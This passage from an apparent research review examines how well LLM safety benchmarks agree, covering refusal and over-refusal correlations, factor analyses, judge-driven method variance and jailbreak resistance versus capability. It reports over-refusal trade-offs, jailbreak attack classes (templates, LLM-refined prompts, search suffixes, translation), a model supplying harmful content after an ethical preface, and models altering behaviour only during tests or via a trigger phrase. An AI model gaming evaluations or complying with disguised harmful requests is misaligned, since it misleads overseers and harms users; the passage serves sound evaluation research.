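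Each model answered up to 1,000 prompts per benchmark, once each, with a limit of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) on answers to refusal prompts. The limit could affect the rankings, because a judge who sees only the start of an answer might count it as safe when harmful content comes later. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a larger Gemma 3 model that opens with an ethical preface and then supplies the harmful content in full.

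Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four more on which models lost points for the form of their answers, which left 48 for the rank correlations. On one of the four with this formatting problem, Llama 2 70B gave no scorable answer. The researchers found the problem by comparing their results with HELM's for the three models that both had tested. The rank correlation with HELM's results averaged 0.25 on the four affected benchmarks and 0.74 on the ten others that both had used.

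### Agreement within and between concepts

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently. Correlations between benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label varied widely, and many were near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 newer ones, so older models do not explain the weak agreement on safety.

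Summarisation aside, two benchmarks for different capabilities correlated about as strongly as two for the same one. The agreement among capability benchmarks may therefore reflect one general ability rather than the specific capabilities they claim to measure. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark.

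One example is BBQ, a widely used bias test. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores did correlate more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

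Models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. The average correlation between good scores on refusal and good scores on over-refusal was −0.42, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

### One level or two

For the 37 benchmarks that mark each response as right or wrong, Desai and colleagues also checked whether one level per AI model predicts held-back responses as well as a separate level for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that the statistical model assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much the AUC rose when each benchmark had its own level.

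| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate levels |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept (all pairs) | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept (all pairs) | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The averages fit the rankings, since safety benchmarks benefit more from separate levels than capability benchmarks do. But the figure for refusal is closer to the one for reasoning than to the safety average, so refusal benchmarks look more alike here than their rank correlations suggest. One reason may be that both versions include the difficulty of each prompt, which accounts for much of their predictive accuracy. A shared level can also distinguish very cautious models from very compliant ones even if similar models swap places in the rankings.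 The published intervals around these gains are extremely narrow, but they come from resampling prompts and don't measure how much the gains would change with other AI models.

The largest gain, 0.062, doesn't show that refusal and over-refusal are two traits. As the researchers explain in a footnote, a single shared level can't represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. They reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but don't mention doing the same for over-refusal. Separate levels would therefore predict much better even if a single tendency to refuse raised one score and lowered the other.

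### Which refusal benchmarks, and which attacks?

Ten of the 48 benchmark scores carry the refusal label. They come from eight benchmarks, because XSafety and SG-Bench each supply two.

| Refusal score | What marks the answers | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Its own trained classifier | None reported |
| SORRY-Bench | Its own fine-tuned language model | None reported |
| WildGuardTest, harmful prompts | Its own trained model | Possibly in some prompts |
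| XSafety, English | General language model | None reported |
| XSafety, German, French and Spanish | General language model | None reported |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | General language model | None reported |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | General language model | None reported |
| SGXSTest, harmful prompts | General language model | None reported |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak task | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | Yes |
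| SG-Bench, multiple choice | Exact match | None reported |

It is unclear whether WildGuardTest's score comes from attacks, because its makers built it for a tool that also deals with jailbreaks. The study does not include StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench, two collections popular in jailbreak research. Only one score clearly comes from attacks, so the group average cannot show whether models keep the same order under attack.

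HarmBench scores are easy to misread because the benchmark began as a way to compare attacks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that the blog post for the HELM Safety leaderboard calls HarmBench a "measure of the efficacy of jailbreaking techniques". The HELM data they analysed consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A high HarmBench score on that leaderboard is therefore evidence of plain refusal.

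Some well-known pairs of benchmarks agree well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate levels for 134 models and found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Both correlated negatively (−0.77 to −0.67) with good scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. These figures also concern plain requests. AdvBench instead grouped with Health-ORSC, a test of contextual harm, and the two correlated at 0.58. Both use string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use language models as judges, so the grouping might reflect the type of judge as much as the type of request.

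Deniz and colleagues compared how seven existing refusal tests ranked up to 24 models with how their own new set of harmful prompts ranked them. The new prompts fall somewhere between plain requests and attacks; 830 come from documented incidents, and 938 are variants with altered wording but the same harmful intent. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Individually, the seven tests had τ values from 0.19 to 0.66 against the new prompts. Ranking models by their average score across the seven tests gave a τ of 0.67, which means that about five pairs in six kept their order. This ranking agreed about equally well with the two kinds of new prompt, at 0.73 and 0.74, so the altered wording at least did not disrupt the ranking.

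The same study shows how a label as loose as "safety" can hide this agreement. The leaderboard that supplied the seven tests combined them with two content-moderation tests, which check whether the model's output contains harmful language. Rankings on those two correlated weakly and negatively with rankings on the new prompts, at −0.16 and −0.23. The combined score of all nine had a τ of −0.02, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.36. This score alone would suggest that the old and new tests were unrelated, although the refusal tests among them agreed moderately well.

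Disagreement can also come from the ceiling effect described earlier. Stewart and colleagues considered four refusal datasets in HELM Safety. Across 81 models, three of them had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, while HarmBench averaged 67%. One of the three was the harmful part of XSTest, which Desai and colleagues kept because their models, many of them small, still differed enough on it.

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Desai and colleagues found that a single level of over-refusal per model described results on pairs of these benchmarks about as well as two separate levels, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models over-refuse far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench. XSTest's harmless questions contain alarming words, which can trigger a refusal on their own. Benchmarks with different refusal rates can still rank models alike, but Deniz and colleagues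 found differences in ranking too. Rankings on their new set of harmless prompts had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.60 with those on OR-Bench and −0.16 with those on XSTest, though the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Does a test's format matter more than its subject?

Language models or trained classifiers mark nine of the ten refusal scores, so some of the agreement among them could be method variance. Desai and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They treated each pair of benchmarks as one observation and fitted an equation of the form

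correlation of the pair = β₀ + β₁ × (same concept) + β₂ × (same format) + error

where each bracket is 1 if the pair shares that feature and 0 if not. Pairs with a benchmark in common are not independent, so the method, a partial Mantel test, judges significance by shuffling the benchmarks many times and refitting.

The researchers first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept, and both were statistically significant. They then merged the first two formats, leaving only the distinction between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others. The coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

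The second result does not prove that the type of judge matters more than the concept a benchmark measures, because the two mostly vary together in the study's benchmarks. The appendix lists eight benchmarks for reasoning, two for comprehension and ten for refusal, which make 190 pairs. A language model judges nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the others. In 155 of the pairs, the two benchmarks share both concept and type of judge or share neither, so only the other 35 pairs can separate the two explanations.

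Sixteen of those 35 pairs combine a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. The two benchmarks in each pair share a format under the two-way division but measure different concepts. But scores on different capabilities generally correlated well in this study, and a general ability would explain that as easily as a common format. The other 19 pairs all involve SG-Bench's multiple-choice test, so the evidence about refusal depends heavily on a single benchmark.

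That benchmark behaves as the format explanation predicts. Its ranking of models correlates at 0.51 with a synthetic reasoning test and at 0.50 with questions from the American law school admission test, and it clusters with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests. But separate levels for the two benchmarks in each pair predicted individual responses noticeably better than a shared level did, with gains of 0.035 and 0.030, which counts against a single trait behind both. The task also differs from that of the refusal tests, because the model picks one of two options. A model might pick the safer option and still comply when a user makes the request directly, so the change of format may also have changed what the benchmark measures.

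The study has stronger evidence of method variance for bias, where several benchmarks each measure both gender and race bias, which is closer to Campbell and Fiske's design. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and race bias themselves, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations within a benchmark averaged 0.72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks' scores for the same type of bias. These tests involve neither harmful requests nor attacks, but they show how much a benchmark's design can affect its scores.

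To test this properly for refusal, testers would need to fill in the missing combinations by marking answers to the same harmful requests both with a language model and in some other way, and doing the same for questions unrelated to refusal. Desai and colleagues replaced one general-purpose judge with another on four benchmarks, and the format effect stayed the same. But both judges were language models, so the swap could not expose a shared bias. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined every prompt set with every scoring protocol for plain requests, and found that the protocols caused more variation than the prompts.

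### Bad tests or a many-sided concept?

Desai and colleagues argue that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user, the setting and the applicable norms. Two refusal benchmarks could then disagree even if both are valid, so the researchers do not blame the benchmarks for the weak agreement.

This is a reasonable defence of the individual tests, but it makes a single ranking harder to justify. If refusal has several aspects, a model's rank on one benchmark shows only how it handles that benchmark's requests. The problem can arise even within a benchmark. About a quarter of the HarmBench items in HELM ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues note that success on those items depends mostly on what the model has memorised.

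*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that benchmarks cover different topics. The researchers compared the prompts in five safety datasets (AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel) but did not test any models on them, so their results don't measure plain refusal or resistance. They used an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar prompts getting similar lists. They then reduced the lists to two dimensions and sorted the prompts into six clusters, with topics such as hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and planning a crime.

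The datasets covered these topics unevenly. Gretel's prompts were concentrated on privacy, and a large share of WildGuardMix's were about self-harm. The median prompt was between 55 and 136 characters long in AEGIS, BeaverTails and AILuminate, and more than 700 in the other two. A model may therefore get short, blunt requests in one dataset and long scenarios in another, even on the same topic.

The paper's headline figure is a silhouette score of 0.470. For each prompt, this is

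s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 would mean perfectly distinct clusters and 0 would mean that they run into each other. The figure describes the separation between topics, not between datasets, so it does not justify calling the benchmarks "orthogonal". It is also somewhat flattering, because Bennion and colleagues chose their settings partly to maximise it, and squeezing the data into two dimensions can distort distances. The uneven coverage is the more useful finding.

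Uneven coverage of topics can reverse a ranking even if every test is accurate. Suppose model A refuses 90% of requests about fraud and 50% of requests for private information, while model B refuses 75% of each. On a benchmark with four fraud prompts for every privacy prompt, A scores 82% and B scores 75%. With the proportions reversed, A drops to 58% and B stays at 75%. Reporting each topic separately would remove this disagreement only where benchmarks agree within a topic. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where the harmfulness of a request depends more on its context.

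## How many dimensions do factor analyses find?

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks two at a time, whereas factor analysis examines all of them together. If every safety benchmark measured the same property, a single factor should account for most of the differences between models. In the largest analysis of safety benchmarks so far, the first factor accounted for less than half of the differences, and the researchers needed two or three factors to describe the rest. Nearly all of this evidence concerns plain refusal and related behaviour, because the benchmarks in these studies rarely include attacks.

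### Capability benchmarks as a comparison

Researchers have run several factor analyses of capability tests, which show what a strong general factor looks like. An early one, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), covered 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, and 27 tasks from HELM. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) tended to score higher on all three, with correlations from 0.49 for language modelling to 0.70 for comprehension. The fit was poor, with an RMSEA of 0.26, which the researchers expected with so few models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same groups of tasks.

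The language-modelling factor could reflect a shared scoring method as well as a shared subject. In three of the four tasks that define it, the model predicts the next piece of a text and is scored in bits per byte, an unusual measure that depends on how much probability the model gave to the actual text.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. They had planned to fit four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but this produced negative variances, which are impossible. They instead used a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of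 parameters, and the rank correlation was 0.62.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that such a general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. The study used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, one of which made up 72% of the variance the five explained together. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. But when Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained.

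Kearns also built a statistical model that included size explicitly. It produced two factors of similar weight, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance, instead of one dominant general factor. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and performance, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to be why the general factor disappeared, so the result is not strong evidence that size had created it.

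One factor also dominates the scores of newer models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks, some of which test professional work or tool use. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

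Developers rarely publish the size of their top models, so Zhu used release date, which predicted about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if each improvement had a separate cause.

### Three factors across eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response to each prompt from up to 192 models and evaluated the responses with each benchmark's own judge. They ran the factor analysis on the models' estimated levels on each benchmark, including only the 134 models with a valid verdict on every prompt.

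A single factor explained 47% of the variance, compared with 66% to 79% in the capability studies that found a general factor across different benchmarks. Its RMSEA was 0.32, more than five times the usual limit. With 134 models and 20 degrees of freedom, that implies a χ² of roughly 290, compared with about 20 if the one-factor model were correct. Two factors explained 69% of the variance but had a CFI of 0.88, below the standard of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and had a CFI of 0.97. The table shows how the three factors grouped the benchmarks.

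| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
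| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Trained scorer of text similarity | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

A model with high refusal strictness declines many harmful requests and many harmless ones. The factor therefore describes how readily a model refuses, not how well it distinguishes the two kinds of request. Its correlation is 0.01 with the truthfulness factor and 0.65 with contextual harm.

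HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely, but AdvBench surprisingly does not group with them. It should have if all three benchmarks measured plain refusal equally well.

The opposing directions also make an average of the eight scores hard to interpret. Pairs of benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.10. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation is −0.18, but reversing the over-refusal score raises it to 0.78. The researchers point out that a developer could raise a simple safety average by making a model refuse more of everything.

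### Why the criteria disagree

Parallel analysis kept three factors when it used only the variance shared between benchmarks, and two when it used principal components, which also include variance specific to each benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the principal-components version tends to keep too few. The CFI supported three factors. The RMSEA improved with every added factor but never reached the usual standard.

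Eight benchmarks are too few to settle how many factors there are. One factor leaves 20 degrees of freedom, two leave 13, three leave 7 and four leave only 2. With so few degrees of freedom, a statistical model can fit the data well even if it is wrong.

Two of the three factors also depend on only two benchmarks each. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC at 0.58. The benchmarks in each pair have something in common, but one moderate correlation isn't enough to identify it, so analysts usually want at least three tests per factor.

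The researchers checked their result by fitting item response models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 prompts. They then tested how well each version predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood of those responses, which is higher when the predictions are better, rose by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalizes complexity, was best with two dimensions. The researchers conclude that at least two dimensions are well supported and use the third to describe what remains.

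Zhu found a similar disagreement with capability benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, but three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The right number of factors thus depends partly on what an analyst wants to do with them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* applied parallel analysis to model rankings on agent-safety and capability benchmarks and kept no factors, so the paper does not infer an underlying safety trait.

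### Do the factors follow the judges?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors after the content of the benchmarks, but each factor also corresponds to a different type of judge. Language models score all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, string matching scores both on the contextual-harm factor, and other trained models score the two on the truthfulness factor. The groups could therefore partly or entirely reflect how the benchmarks are scored (method variance) rather than different kinds of safety. This explanation is an inference from the paper's list of judges and does not appear in the paper or its appendices.

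The match is a little less neat than it looks, because it counts SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned judge as another language model and groups a classifier with a similarity scorer. By the paper's own labels, only two types of judge appear more than once. Three benchmarks use an "LLM judge" and two use string matching. Sorting the eight benchmarks at random into groups of four, two and two would put those three in the large group and those two in a group of their own with a probability of only 1 in 70, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. But benchmark makers choose judges to suit their material, so similar material could produce the same pattern.

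The content labels fit two benchmarks badly. AdvBench is a set of plainly harmful instructions, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for what it measures. The researchers' own table lists Do-Not-Answer as a refusal test, but it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. Both groupings are easier to explain by the type of judge than by the type of request.

String matching could create a factor through differences in wording. Suppose two models decline the same requests, but one opens with a stock apology and the other explains why the request is dangerous. A language model grader would probably mark both answers as refusals, but a rule that searches for set phrases could count the second as compliance. The second model would then do badly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC and well on HarmBench, though it behaved the same way on all three.

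The judges can't explain everything. The correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm holds across two types of judge, so the benchmarks on these factors have something else in common. The models' behaviour also offers a simple explanation for the refusal factor, because a strict model declines more requests of every kind. AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't show the trade-off with over-refusal that the other harmful-request benchmarks on the refusal factor do. If string matching only added the effects of a model's wording to a measure of the same strictness, a weaker trade-off should remain. AdvBench's requests may be so blatant that even models that rarely over-refuse decline them.

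The truthfulness factor could also come from general capability, which Ren and others had already linked to many safety scores, as Desai and colleagues note. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmark, so their analysis can't separate the two.

The judge plausibly explains the odd positions of AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, but it is a poor explanation of the refusal factor as a whole. The format test by Desai and colleagues also suggested that the type of scoring can matter, although few of their benchmark pairs could separate the scoring type from the concept being measured. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released the models' responses, so anyone could rescore the AdvBench responses with a language model and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, string matching would have caused the split.

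### One judge and one set of prompts

Studies that use the same judge throughout avoid this problem. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in English and nine other languages. They tested 61 configurations of models from five families and sampled ten responses to each prompt. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variance as the second, above the ratio of 3 they required to treat safety as one dimension. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

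MultiJail's results mix plain refusal with resistance to a single kind of attack, translation into a little-used language. That attack often didn't work, since 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, where no translation disguises the requests.

The study's design also made finding a single factor more likely. All the prompts for each analysis came from one dataset, and the configurations were variants of only 16 base models, most of them repeated with different settings for randomness. Models in the Grok family gave unsafe responses up to 28.1% of the time, while no other family exceeded 11.8%. An outlying family can inflate a factor, just as extreme models inflate a correlation. Correlations between models also cannot establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests through "a shared mechanism".

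Random variation has the opposite effect and can hide a single dimension. When the researchers simulated models that differed on exactly one trait, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. They collected only one response per prompt on XSafety, which may partly explain why the single factor looked weaker there. Random variation affects analyses of benchmark totals less, because each total averages over many prompts.

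Stewart and colleagues found more than one dimension within HarmBench itself, using results from HELM for 81 models. They compared statistical models by how well each predicted verdicts held back from the fitting. The best version with a single level per AI model gave the actual verdicts a typical probability of about 72%. Separate levels for direct requests, requests with longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to about 77%. (These percentages are geometric means, converted from the published log-loss.)

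Copyright appears to account for much of the improvement. Levels for direct and longer requests correlated at 0.79, but the level for copyrighted text correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. With the copyright items removed, separating direct from longer requests raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. The gain appeared in every repetition, so the two kinds of request do differ slightly, but a single refusal score describes them fairly well. This evidence again concerns plain refusal.

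The same study also tested measurement invariance between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall levels, verdicts on 13 of 398 items still differed by developer. When the study used separate levels for the three kinds of request, only one item did. This suggests that much of the apparent developer effect came from combining different behaviours in one score. It doesn't prove that the remaining items treat both developers' models equally, because the separate levels can absorb real differences between developers. The comparison also had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models to draw on.

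### Short tests and altered behaviour

A benchmark whose prompts mostly measure the same thing should not need all of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with adaptive testing, which chooses each new prompt according to the model's answers so far. The information a prompt provides at a given level is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is its discrimination and P is the probability of a safe response. Information is highest when P is 0.5. For a prompt with a discrimination of 2, it is 1 at that point and 0.19 when the model is 95% certain to respond safely, so an evenly balanced prompt is worth about five that the model will almost surely pass.

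On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, around ten adaptively chosen prompts ranked models almost the same way as the full benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage of adaptive over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and by 50 prompts it had disappeared for five of the eight benchmarks.

The researchers also made a fixed 25-prompt test for each factor. The refusal strictness test had clearly lower error than random prompts (0.047 against 0.062), but the contextual harm test was barely better than random (0.065 against 0.067). A short test can save money, but it doesn't make the score more valid, because at best it reproduces the full benchmark's score, including any errors of its judge.

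Item response theory can also show when a model's answers don't fit its usual pattern. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a test, then looked for improbable combinations of passes and failures. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. This caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest harm category and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one.

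Comparing a model with its own earlier level worked better for uniform caution and caught 84% of those runs. The instruction had raised the level by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the researchers assume a normal distribution of models with a standard deviation of 1. That is enough to move an average model past about 95% of the others, so plain refusal on HarmBench depends heavily on the system prompt. The researchers used instructions to produce the altered behaviour, so their detection rates may not hold for a model trained to hide it.

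An unchanged model name also doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior. When the researchers retested one service after two months, its verdicts differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, although the model's name was the same. Variation between repeated runs would account for a difference of about 2%.

### Only one benchmark with disguised requests

Of the eight benchmarks in the factor analysis, only the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) seems designed to test resistance to attack. It is about "stylistic robustness", so its prompts probably disguise harmful requests by changing their style. AHB loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which is some evidence that models that decline plain requests also tend to decline disguised ones. However, language models judge the responses in all three benchmarks, so this shared method could explain part of the agreement.

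Researchers also can't find a separate resistance factor with only one such benchmark, because a factor consists of variance that several tests share. Factor analysis treats variance found only in AHB as peculiar to that benchmark, even if it reflects a real and general ability to withstand attacks. To learn whether resistance has one dimension or many, researchers would have to analyse several benchmarks that each apply a different class of attack.

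## Is resistance distinct from general capability and from over-refusal?

Even if a single factor explained every score on resistance tests, that factor might not be resistance. More capable models could do better on these tests, as they do on most others, or the best scores could belong to models that refuse almost everything. Scores on tests with attacks have low correlations with general capability, which is evidence against the first explanation, though weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. The second explanation is harder to dismiss, because models that withstand attacks well usually also refuse more harmless requests.

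### A single score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on simply by making a model more capable. (Their title is a name for presenting such gains as progress on safety.) They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, standardised them and found the first principal component. A model's capability score is

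C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is its standardised score on one test and each w is that test's weight in the component. This single number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The researchers calculated the rank correlation of each safety benchmark with these capability scores and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They reversed benchmark scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

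### Older robustness tests and jailbreaks

Ren and colleagues compared two kinds of test that are both called "adversarial robustness". The older kind uses harmless questions altered or selected to cause mistakes. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool the models of the time. AdvGLUE adds typos, changed words and irrelevant sentences to questions about language, and AdvGLUE++ uses stronger changes of wording. The other kind applies jailbreak attacks to the harmful requests in HarmBench.

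| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| Suffixes found by automated search | −0.284 | −0.092 |

A model has to understand a garbled question to answer it correctly, so the older tests' high correlations with capability are unsurprising. The garbling may add very little to these correlations, since scores on AdvGLUE's unaltered source questions already correlated with capability at 0.617.

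The jailbreak correlations are negative, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, but this tendency is uncertain. For 26 unrelated models, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of −0.70 to −0.05 for the jailbreaks refined by a language model, and the intervals for the other two attacks include zero. All three sets also consist of transfer attacks, which testers had built on other models, so a model might withstand an attack only because the attack wasn't designed for it. The correlations therefore apply only to resistance to transfer attacks, and only in models from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

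Later models don't show the same negative relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, measured capability as the average of rescaled scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. It measured jailbreak safety with 50 harmful requests under three published attack templates. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08. In a larger set of 41 models it was 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. These results don't establish a trend from negative to positive, because the two studies used different attacks and different measures of capability, and the difference between the audit's two correlations could be due to chance.

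The developer seems to matter more to jailbreak safety than capability does. The audit adjusted jailbreak safety for capability and then compared seven developers with at least three models each. The differences between developers had an effect size of 0.57, on a scale where 0 means developers don't differ and 1 means they account for all the remaining variation in rank. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

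Comparisons by model size are just as inconsistent. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate (here, the share of attack prompts that succeeded). This would mean that larger models resist better, but the correlation covers only seven models and is not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. On the new harmful prompts written by Deniz and colleagues, which fall between plain requests and attacks, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters responded safely 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the one with 27 billion.

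### Two opposite effects of capability

These mixed results make sense if capability affects resistance scores in two ways. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, which makes it safer. But it may also be better at decoding the request, and its answer will be more useful to the attacker if it complies. A weak model can score well because it didn't understand the attack.

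The chance that an attacker gets useful help is roughly

P(help) = P(understands) × P(complies, having understood) × P(useful, having complied)

In an invented example, a weak model understands 30% of disguised harmful requests, complies with 80% of those it understands, and gives a useful answer in half of the cases where it complies. The attacker gets help with 12% of requests. A strong model understands 95%, complies with 20% of those, and gives a useful answer in 90% of the cases where it complies, so the attacker gets help with about 17%. The weak model scores as more resistant, even though it is four times as likely to comply with a harmful request that it understands.

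There is some evidence that recognizing harm better can make a model refuse more dangerous requests. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous from a particular user, such as a question about starting a fire quickly from someone with a record of arson. In one experiment, each model first worked out what it should avoid telling the user and then answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate on the dangerous requests rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it became slightly more helpful with harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate rose from 18.4% to 40.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 22.8% to 27.5%, and the smallest Qwen model's fell from 15.3% to 10.5%. Capability doesn't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-4o mini gained 21 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost six. The experiment involved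 no attack, so it shows only that some models refuse more when they think about hidden harm first.

Recognising harm also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to take part in it. R-Judge, a benchmark in the audit, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. More capable models did this better, with a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU and balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally. After adjustment for capability, though, balanced accuracy correlated with jailbreak safety at −0.20, which is not distinguishable from zero in 20 models.

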